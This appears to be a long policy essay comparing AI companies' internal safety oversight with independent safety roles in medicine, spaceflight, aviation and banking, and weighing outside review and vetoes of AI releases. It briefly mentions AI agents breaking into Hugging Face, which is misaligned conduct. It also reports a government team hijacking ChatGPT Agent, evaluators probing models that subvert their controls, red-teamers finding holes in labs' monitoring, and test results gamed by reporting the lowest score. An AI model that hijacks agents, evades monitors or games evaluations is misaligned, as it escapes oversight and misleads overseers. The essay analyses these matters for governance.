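OpenAI didn't publicly announce either of the first two changes when it made them. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Candela seems to have moved by choice, since he wrote that he wanted to get back to building things after years in management. Turnover matters even when the reasons are innocent, because a new head has to learn the tests and win the trust of the executives who receive the results.

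In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The company reportedly called this part of "streamlining" before it goes public, at a time when Altman was asking staff to give up "side quests". Senior staff on existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity.

The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) includes a correction and an apology, and reports that the only change was Scandinaro's departure from the post. Constantin says the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

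Both sides agree that specialists run the work by subject and that nobody holds the old post, but they disagree about whether the result is still a team. Constantin worries that no single team now sees the whole picture. OpenAI can answer that Jain does, but she also runs other safety work. The gap would matter most for dangers that span several subjects. For example, the company's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex was about cyber ability combined with long-range autonomy.

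The change may also have been smaller than it sounded. OpenAI told Obsolete in April 2025 that it had spread its preparedness work across several teams. Either the company brought the work back together before 2026, or the reports described an arrangement that was already partly in place.

The summer's departures from OpenAI look more like a company-wide reshuffle before a share sale than a purge of safety staff. The head of ethics, the chief futurist and the head of safety systems had all recently left, but so had the chief operating officer, and the chief revenue officer was about to go, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported. Still, OpenAI reorganized the people who assess catastrophic risk only weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when continuity would have been most useful.

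### Cases at other companies

OpenAI features in most of these episodes, and its conduct may be only part of the reason. Musk's lawsuit put its executives under oath, its former directors and safety researchers have talked to reporters at length, and ChatGPT made it the company readers most wanted to hear about. Also, a company can be accused of bypassing a review body only if it has one. Meta's framework refers only to "a leadership team", so it is hard to say what would count as bypassing it.

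Microsoft was at least as responsible as OpenAI for the India test, since it ran the test and then denied using GPT-4. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules.

**Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Obsolete notes that Fortune reported this as a breach of commitments Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Google's defence, too, depended on how it classified its product: it said the release was experimental. It published a short report some weeks later. DeepMind had also spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure within Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google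 had ended the talks, so any safety council at DeepMind works inside an ordinary corporate division.

**Meta** split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI group, The Information reported. The company said it would keep investing in responsible development and that the staff would continue to support that work across Meta. The researchers may have gained influence over products, but they now answered to the people in charge of shipping those products.

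**xAI** missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published it in August. It released Grok 4 in July without a system card, which it also published in August. At the 2026 trial Musk, who runs the company, admitted that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. The usual terms are "system card" and "model card", so the question may have confused him. His knowledge of these documents matters because he probably has the final say on releases, given that xAI's framework names nobody who approves them.

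**Anthropic** has disclosed most of its bad news itself, including the four shortfalls of 2024. Two changes to its rules were more significant. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard just before the standard first applied, and it later dropped the general requirement for specified safeguards. Neither was a bypass, because the board can make such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if the company removes a requirement shortly before it would have applied to a model, people worried about that model are no better protected than if the company had ignored it. If Anthropic followed its policy, it consulted the trust on both changes, but it hasn't published what the trustees said.

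## Independent safety authority in other industries

Anthropic could narrow or drop those requirements because it had written them, but a drug manufacturer in the European Union can't do the same with the rule that a qualified expert must certify every batch. Several other industries also give safety authority to people who work inside or alongside a company, and investigators have documented how some of these arrangements failed.

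### The Qualified Person in medicine manufacturing

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires companies that make or import medicines there to have at least one Qualified Person available. This person must certify in a register that each batch meets the requirements, and the company can't sell a batch without that certification. The register must be available to inspectors for at least five years.

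A Qualified Person checks each batch against national law, Good Manufacturing Practice (the rules for running a plant) and the medicine's marketing authorisation, according to GMP Publishing's *What are the responsibilities of the Qualified Person*. The authorisation specifies what the product contains and how the company makes and tests it.

Nobody could do all of this checking alone. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* explains that an EU annex in effect since April 2016 lists 21 responsibilities she can delegate, as long as she has "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". A similar rule would help at Heron's developer. The person who signed off the model wouldn't need to run the test of laboratory know-how, but she would need to know how the testing team kept its questions out of the training data.

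The European Union leaves enforcement to its member states, which must use administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. They can suspend a Qualified Person as soon as they start proceedings against her. This gives her a personal reason to refuse a bad batch, which she can also cite to a manager pressing her to release it.

She has less protection against her employer. The directive doesn't forbid a company to dismiss her, but the company must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly. The directive doesn't require her to be independent either, since a manufacturer with the right qualifications may take the role himself.

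In 2018 European regulators recalled many blood-pressure medicines containing valsartan because the active ingredient, made by a Chinese supplier, contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The supplier had changed its production process in 2012. Routine tests didn't cover NDMA, so Qualified Persons had presumably been certifying contaminated batches for years while following the rules.

### NASA's technical authority

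The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, debris from the structure connecting the shuttle to its fuel tank had struck the left wing, according to NASA. Foam had come off the tank on earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it. Investigators found that cost and schedule had been taking priority over safety. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", Warwick reported.

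The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* proposed an independent Technical Engineering Authority. Only this body would be able to grant waivers, which let a shuttle fly even though something on it doesn't meet a technical requirement. It would also verify launch readiness for itself. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

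The board also said the independent authority should decide what counted as an anomaly. The Kennedy Space Center and its contractor had been calling some stray objects "processing debris" instead of using the industry's standard term, and the board told them to stop using "statistically deceptive definitions". The same question of who decides the classification arose when OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because it wasn't a frontier model.

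NASA adopted a version of this. Technical authority now belongs to engineers and safety officials who are funded separately and work outside each programme's chain of command. A programme manager can't overrule them, but the head of NASA can. According to NASA's plan for implementing the reforms, the agency also set up an engineering and safety centre that does its own testing and analysis, so someone with doubts doesn't have to depend on the programme's data.

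In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle launch because they were worried that foam could break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, decided to launch anyway. Neither man tried to stop the flight, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle landed safely.

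One safe landing doesn't show that Griffin judged the risk correctly. But he had to overrule two named officials, and the public knew this before the launch. OpenAI's chief executive can reject his advisory group's recommendation without customers ever knowing.

No regulator can punish NASA for breaking these rules. The inquiry board asked the agency to report to Congress each year on its reforms, which creates some pressure, but much less than a drug company faces.

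### Boeing's certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify aircraft and designs on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but they legally represent the FAA in this work and can refuse to find that a design or an aircraft complies. The FAA uses them mainly for their expertise. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers.

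Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down on the reading of a single sensor. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, documented four instances in which Boeing's certifiers failed to represent the FAA's interests:

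- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume four seconds. Four certifiers knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 a certifier agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Staff feared that calling it new would mean a "greater certification and training impact".
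- In 2016 a certifier raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes, but didn't tell the FAA.
- Another certifier knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a warning light that didn't work, and did nothing to inform the regulator.

Some of these lapses broke no FAA rule, which makes them more worrying. The certifiers had a legal role and detailed standards, but their careers were at Boeing. More than 520 members of the certifying unit took part in a company survey in November 2016. Of the certifiers who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later stressed to the committee that 97% understood the reporting process, but employees can understand a process and still be afraid to use it.

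Managers at the FAA, Boeing's regulator, sometimes sided with the company against the agency's technical experts, including in a dispute about lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

US law now prohibits supervisors at manufacturers like Boeing from interfering with certifiers, with a civil penalty for each violation (*49 U.S.C. § 44742*). Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving certifiers other duties that conflict with certifying. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer isn't a federal certifier, but Jared Kaplan's holding that role while also chief science officer would probably have conflicted with the rule on other duties.

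The law hasn't ended the pressure. According to MPR News (2025), the FAA found that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed one of its members to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply. The FAA proposed the legal maximum of $3,139,319 in fines for this and hundreds of other violations, which is small for a company of Boeing's size.

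The way Boeing regained some of its certification authority is a useful precedent. The FAA took over issuing final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported comparable findings on production quality in its own weeks and Boeing's, and it returned the task to Boeing on 20 July.

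This was much better than a promise to improve, although Boeing knew which weeks it was responsible for. According to View from the Wing's account of the inspector general's findings, a 2023 plan to restore Boeing's authority had no objective criteria and relied on three inspections for the 787. *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 2026) reported that the inspector general has since opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers.

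### Chief risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer runs the department that estimates how much the bank could lose and checks that traders and lenders stay within its limits. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve has required large banking groups to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer's pay must be consistent with giving an objective view of the risks. A 2013 EU directive gives a bank's head of risk direct access to the directors who supervise management, and forbids the bank to remove the head of risk without those directors' approval.

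These rules don't give the officer a legal veto over a loan or a trade. Banks usually let risk staff block a deal that exceeds a limit, but the board can raise the limit. If the bank gets this wrong, its supervisors can fine it or restrict its business.

There is some evidence that the officer's position matters. In 2012, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that US banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better for shareholders during the crisis than those whose officer reported to the chief executive. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. In 2013 they reported that banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses.

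Neither study can prove that the reporting line caused the difference, because a cautious board may both lend carefully and listen to its risk officer. Good shareholder returns also don't show that a bank imposed less risk on the public, which is what matters for AI.

A bank can also weaken the risk officer's role by dismissing the officer or leaving the job empty. Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, said he lost his job in 2004 after warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS, which rejected his account, had to be rescued in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and collapsed the following March. A rule that requires the post should therefore include a deadline for filling it.

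### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

In many drug trials, neither the patients nor the company's staff know who is getting the drug. A data monitoring committee of outside doctors and at least one statistician reviews each group's results while the trial is running. It can advise the sponsor, usually the drug company, to continue, change or stop the trial. US rules require a committee only for some emergency research on patients who can't give consent, but sponsors of large trials commonly appoint one.

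A drug trial's sponsor makes the final decision after hearing from the trial's safety committee, as OpenAI's leadership does after hearing from its advisory group. But sponsors find the committee's advice hard to ignore. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients recommended stopping because 82 patients taking the drug had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer ended the trial at once and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

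Pfizer had good reasons of its own to stop. But even a reckless sponsor would have to deal with regulators, ethics boards and hospital doctors, who could all refuse to cooperate once they learned of the advice. An advisory group at an AI developer has no comparable outsiders to act on its recommendation.

Committees also follow rules agreed in advance. If researchers test a useless drug five times as the data come in, using the usual 5% standard each time, it will look effective at least once in about 14% of trials. Committees therefore ask for much stronger evidence at the early checks.

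Formal stopping rules don't remove every bias. In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that studied the same questions and ran to the end. On average, the relative risks in the shortened trials were 0.71 times those in the full trials. If full trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, shortened trials would typically suggest a cut of about 43% (1 − 0.8 × 0.71). The exaggeration appeared whether or not a trial had a formal stopping rule.

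### The features that recur

| | Legal duty on a named person | Separate reporting line and budget | Protection from dismissal | Written standards | Regulator behind the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person | Yes | Not required | The regulator must hear of an unexpected replacement | Detailed | Yes |
| NASA's technical authority | No, NASA's own rules | Yes | Programme managers don't control the post | Detailed, with waivers | No |
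| Boeing's certifiers | Yes, on the FAA's behalf | No, Boeing pays them | Interference is illegal | Detailed | Yes, but it often deferred to Boeing |
| Bank chief risk officer | Yes, at large banks | Reports to the board as well | In the EU, directors must approve removal | The bank's own limits, within legal rules | Yes |
| Data monitoring committee | Rarely | Outsiders, whom the sponsor pays | Members have careers elsewhere | A charter agreed in advance | Yes, for most drug trials |

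None of the five has every feature in full. Boeing's certifiers had a legal duty, written standards and a regulator, but they depended on the company for pay and promotion. This is only one case, but it gives reason to doubt that a legal title will protect an employee from her own management. Data monitoring committees often have no legal duty, but they still do fairly well because their members don't need the sponsor's approval to keep their main jobs.

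Anthropic's officer and OpenAI's advisory group compare poorly with most of these, because neither has published protection from dismissal or a separate budget. California's law puts its duties on the developer and doesn't require any particular person to sign a determination.

### What carries over to an AI developer

Several people have proposed roles like these for AI companies. Jonas Schuett has argued for internal auditors and the three lines of defence, drawing on banking and other established industries. In a 2023 survey he led, most of the 51 experts who replied agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should have a chief risk officer.

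Critics can reply that a Qualified Person has a specification to check against and an AI safety officer doesn't. METR and Anthropic, for example, interpreted much of the same evidence on automated research differently. An officer with a legal duty to certify that a model's risks are "sufficiently" low might refuse to certify any model, or approve whatever her employer had already concluded. Aviation and medicine also corrected their standards after accidents, but AI developers have not yet had a catastrophe of the kind their thresholds describe, and nobody wants them to learn from one.

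This is a serious objection to copying the Qualified Person outright, but a weaker one to copying the other roles, because trial monitors and mission engineers also decide before the evidence is complete.

The comparison with clinical trial monitors is limited because they observe harm directly, while most tests of AI models measure only a proxy for it. Monitors may be unsure how dangerous a drug is, but they can compare deaths between two randomly assigned groups.

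NASA's engineers are a better comparison. In 2006 nobody could calculate exactly how likely the foam was to come off and damage the shuttle, and reasonable officials disagreed. NASA's rules specified who could object, who could overrule an objection and who would have to answer for it, but left the dispute itself to the officials.

The 737 MAX case also weakens the contrast between industries with settled safety standards and those without. Aviation had some of the most detailed safety rules in the world, but people still had to decide whether MCAS counted as a new function, and that decision was crucial. No rulebook can answer every such question in advance, which is a reason to have people without a delivery date to meet decide them.

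The sensible approach for AI is to separate certifying facts from deciding safety thresholds. A developer could appoint someone like a Qualified Person now to certify whether the required tests took place, whether the report included the evaluators' doubts, and whether the released model was the one they had tested. This person would apply the company's own framework, so disputes about the right threshold wouldn't prevent certification.

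Someone more like NASA's technical authority would judge whether the threshold was crossed or the safeguards were enough. This person would not need to be certain. The chief executive could overrule the judgment, but only in writing and under the chief executive's own name. The same authority would also decide what counted as a new model or a serious incident.

AI companies could also agree in advance how many times they will look at the data, as the trial monitors do. Suppose Heron's true ability is above the 70% mark, but its score varies from run to run, and one run in four comes out below 70%. If the testing team runs the test four times and reports the lowest score, Heron will appear safe about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). This is wrong whatever the right threshold is, and a rule fixing the number of runs would prevent it.

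Protection against dismissal would be easy to add. California could require large developers to tell the state within a few days when the holder of such a post leaves, much as EU manufacturers must report the unexpected replacement of a Qualified Person. Someone with legal powers could then soon ask the officer why she left, though the rule wouldn't stop a company from firing her for being stubborn.

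Boeing's experience is also a warning for governments. If a state licenses AI releases, it will be tempted to rely on the developers' own staff, as the FAA relied on Boeing's, because most of the experts work there. It would then need enough experts of its own to notice when those staff were withholding information.

Personal penalties need the most care. It is fair to suspend a Qualified Person who signs for a batch without checking it. But punishing an AI officer for an honest mistake about an immature test would soon lead her successors to refuse everything or avoid the job. The law should punish her for hiding evidence or certifying a test that never took place, not for honest errors of judgment.

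## Whether outsiders should review or veto decisions

Even a well-protected safety officer works for the company whose models she judges, while an outsider does not. Outside roles range from giving advice to stopping a release, and the table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Role | Who acts | On what evidence | If the outsider disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Experts the company invites | What the company chooses to show them | The company can ignore them, and the public may never know |
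| Published review after the decision | An evaluator under contract | The internal risk assessment, sometimes with more data | The public reads the objection while the model stays in use |
| Review before the decision | An evaluator or a government testing body | A draft assessment or an unreleased model | The company can go ahead, but it already knows the objection |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff working inside the company | Internal systems, records and conversations | They can publish, within the limits of their contract |
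| Mandatory audit opinion | An auditor whom the law requires | Whatever the law entitles the auditor to see | The opinion carries whatever consequence the law attaches to it |
| Power to block | A regulator | Its own tests and anything it can demand | The company has to stop, or go to court |

### Advice and published review

Private advice works best when an outsider finds a concrete problem. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's team first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking an agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A company needs little persuading to fix a flaw like that, but it can much more easily set aside an adviser who thinks a whole model is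 too risky.

Publication makes advice harder to ignore, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes rules for it. The policy requires outside reviewers to understand how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Reviewers must also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The policy bans financial interests and close personal ties for reviewers and everyone above them in their own organization. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers.

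Anthropic may withhold parts of the report from the reviewers only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because they are sensitive. It asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and ways to reduce the risk. They also comment on whether the public version leaves out anything that matters to their disagreements. Apart from confidential information, they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

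Anthropic's policy requires outside review of heavily redacted reports on models past the automated research threshold, but even then Anthropic doesn't have to answer the criticism or change anything because of it.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. For its work on that report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

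The review showed that outsiders could find serious weaknesses in a report's argument even after the report had passed Anthropic's own approval process. It didn't show that the models were dangerous, because a bad argument can still reach a correct conclusion.

In October, METR reviewed a different section of the August report, on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as relatively lightweight because they had only the internal report to go on. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the reviewers questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but requested no redactions, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's review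 of their text.

A company's veto can influence reviewers who want to be invited back, even if the company never uses it. METR had better terms and much greater access for its November review of the research section. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. That review, unlike the other, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold. The greater access may not explain this less reassuring finding, because the two reviews covered different dangers, but the finding is what one would expect if access mattered.

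### Review before the decision

METR also tests some models before release, and in 2026 it published summaries of such evaluations for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Governments test models before release too. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that American and British testers examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and found that jailbreaks could get it to answer requests it should have refused.

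A company can act on an objection more easily before a launch than after it. Suppose Heron's outside reviewer warns two weeks before the launch that test questions may have leaked. Staff could write new questions and rerun the test before anyone has promised customers a date. If she raises the concern a month after launch, the company has to decide whether to withdraw a product that people are using.

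But the reviewer would still have no power over the decision, and the company could read her objections and launch the next day. The company would find it harder to ignore her if the person who accepts the residual risk had to answer each of her main objections in writing, and the company had to publish the answers with the system card.

Transluce, one of OpenAI's four new outside assessors, intends to examine in 2027 how the company uses test results to decide that a model is ready for the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). That would bring an outsider closer to the release decision than most evaluators ever get.

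### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing employee-level access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also accept evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

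Anthropic's arrangement has started. By 15 October it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors a month later. Apollo Research's agreement has the most detailed public terms, which UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch. Apollo hadn't said when its work would begin.

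| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they can examine | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can | Evidence on four agreed claims about whether models undermine their controls, for agreed models and periods |
| What they can't | Customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
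| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | OpenAI selects the employees; Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

METR has a clear advantage at Anthropic over Apollo at OpenAI, because METR can look for problems that nobody listed in a contract. Apollo must start from claims that OpenAI agreed to let it test. Those claims address worthwhile questions, such as whether training rewarded models for subverting their controls, and OpenAI promised not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable. But an evaluator who can't choose whom to interview will struggle to learn what the company would rather not discuss.

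thezvi argues that these terms don't meet Altman's pledge, and that OpenAI's announcement cited its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge. That seems right about Apollo. It's a little less clear for METR's work at OpenAI, because METR can decide what to investigate in one of its two assessments there, Infobae reported. ITPro adds that this work focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

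Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have METR's freedom either. The company is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier, though Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. There is more reason than usual to be cautious about what reviewers publish on weapons.

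Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks but admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The six would have to read a huge number of internal documents while also designing their own tests.

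The more important difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business. If METR's team decided that a model was too dangerous to use, it could write a report but could not restrict the model's use.

### A mandatory audit opinion

An audit would give outsiders a formal role in safety decisions without letting them make those decisions. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the law require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described this as a call for binding audits.

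Financial auditors offer a useful model because they have four options. They can accept a company's accounts, accept them with exceptions, reject them, or decline to give an opinion when they can't get enough evidence. METR's verdict in May was close to the last of these. It found that Anthropic hadn't supported its conclusion, but left open whether the conclusion was true.

An opinion like that could lead to restrictions short of a ban. If Heron's auditor couldn't establish whether test questions had leaked, the law could limit the model to vetted laboratories until somebody found out. The company would then have a reason to collect good evidence, because uncertainty would limit who could use its model.

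In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would decide what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough. He doubts that anyone could write requirements that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game, or for Anthropic if it chose to. As an example, he cites the separate framework that Anthropic keeps for California's law alongside its main safety policy.

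The worry about checklists is fair, but it's less of a problem if the auditor can choose what to test. The terms of access may therefore matter more than the wording of the report.

### Who can already block a model

The European Union has given its regulator powers that go beyond auditing. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the source code.

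This power lets the Commission reverse a decision but doesn't require its approval beforehand, so Heron would reach European customers on Tuesday and stay available until the Commission acted. The Act also applies mainly to models placed on the EU market, so the power is poorly suited to dangers that arise on a developer's own network.

In the United States, government testing of AI models before release has relied on voluntary agreements. The government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wrote in June 2026 that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He was still asking for mandatory tests in November, which implies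 that federal law didn't yet require them.

#### Amodei's November proposal

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in some detail:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
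- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could extend the wait.
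- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

The law would cover only frontier companies. States could set stricter requirements, and a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

The second and fourth principles differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. A release it could have blocked goes ahead, but a developer under a waiting period still has to wait, which gives human researchers two or three months to study the model. Agencies are often slow and understaffed, so the waiting period may be the more reliable protection. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on itself, much shorter than the period Amodei wants the law to require.

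Under the fifth principle, somebody still has to decide when a model has passed a level of ability and whether its safeguards match, which is the hardest part of every safety framework. Amodei gives no figures for these levels and would leave them to a qualified agency. The agency would face the same ambiguous test scores that Heron's staff did, but without the pressure of a planned launch.

### Critics on both sides

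Some critics think Anthropic's proposals bind too little. Before the November essay, a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress leaked. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety legislation, complained that the bill would replace significant parts of state law, apparently including states' ability to block dangerous deployments. He also thought it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. His November principles are closer to Calvin's position, since they include a power to block and leave states free to go further in most areas. How useful that power is will depend on the legal standard a regulator has to meet, because a regulator that had to prove imminent catastrophe could rarely use it.

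Mowshowitz makes the same point about testing. He notes that the major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, so a law that only required tests would change little. He wants Anthropic to explain how the tests would get "teeth".

Others fear the regulators themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. He also argues that rules written around companies with large legal teams would let incumbents keep new competitors out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports both objections.

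The second argument seems weaker for now, since Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies and its costs would fall on the incumbents first. It would be stronger if a newcomer reached the frontier and had to pay for the same evaluators as a company worth a trillion dollars. Le Pogam's point about officials is better, because a government could use a safety veto to punish a developer for something unrelated. Amodei lists a clash with the Department of War among the decisions that cost Anthropic money in the past year.

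The usual protections would make an abusive veto harder. The regulator could have to give written reasons tied to a particular danger, the block could expire unless the regulator renewed it, and a court could hear an appeal within days. Amodei's plan calls for clear procedures before an authority stops a model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). However, these protections would also slow down a justified veto unless the block took effect during the appeal.

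### Speed and mistakes

Outside review has been slow. In November, METR published a review of Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier. Four days later, Anthropic published the safety document for a newer model. A regulator this slow would either delay every release by months or judge models that the company had already replaced.

Negotiating access and gathering data probably took up much of that time. Evaluators who already work inside the company could start while a model is still in training, which is one of the best arguments for embedding them. The veto could also apply only to large increases in a model's abilities.

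A regulator will also block some harmless models. Suppose one reviews twenty models a year, of which nineteen are harmless and one has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. Suppose it stops the dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly blocks 10% of the harmless ones for two months, at Heron's cost of $80 million each. In an average year, it would block 1.9 harmless models at a cost of $152 million and prevent $1.6 billion in expected damage (0.8 × 0.01 × $200 billion).

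The veto is well worth having on these invented figures, even though most of the models it blocked would have been harmless. But if the dangerous model's chance of disaster were only 1 in 2,000, as in the earlier Heron example, the veto would prevent just $80 million in expected damage and cost nearly twice that. This supports limiting the veto to the most capable models. The calculation also leaves out what customers lose during a delay and the possibility that a developer in another country takes the lead. That last concern is one reason Amodei opposes a full pause.

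### Whether outsiders know enough

Anthropic concedes in its policy that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for reviewing reports like its own. Outsiders have nevertheless been good at finding faults. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result at OpenAI, after one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on the same kind of work.

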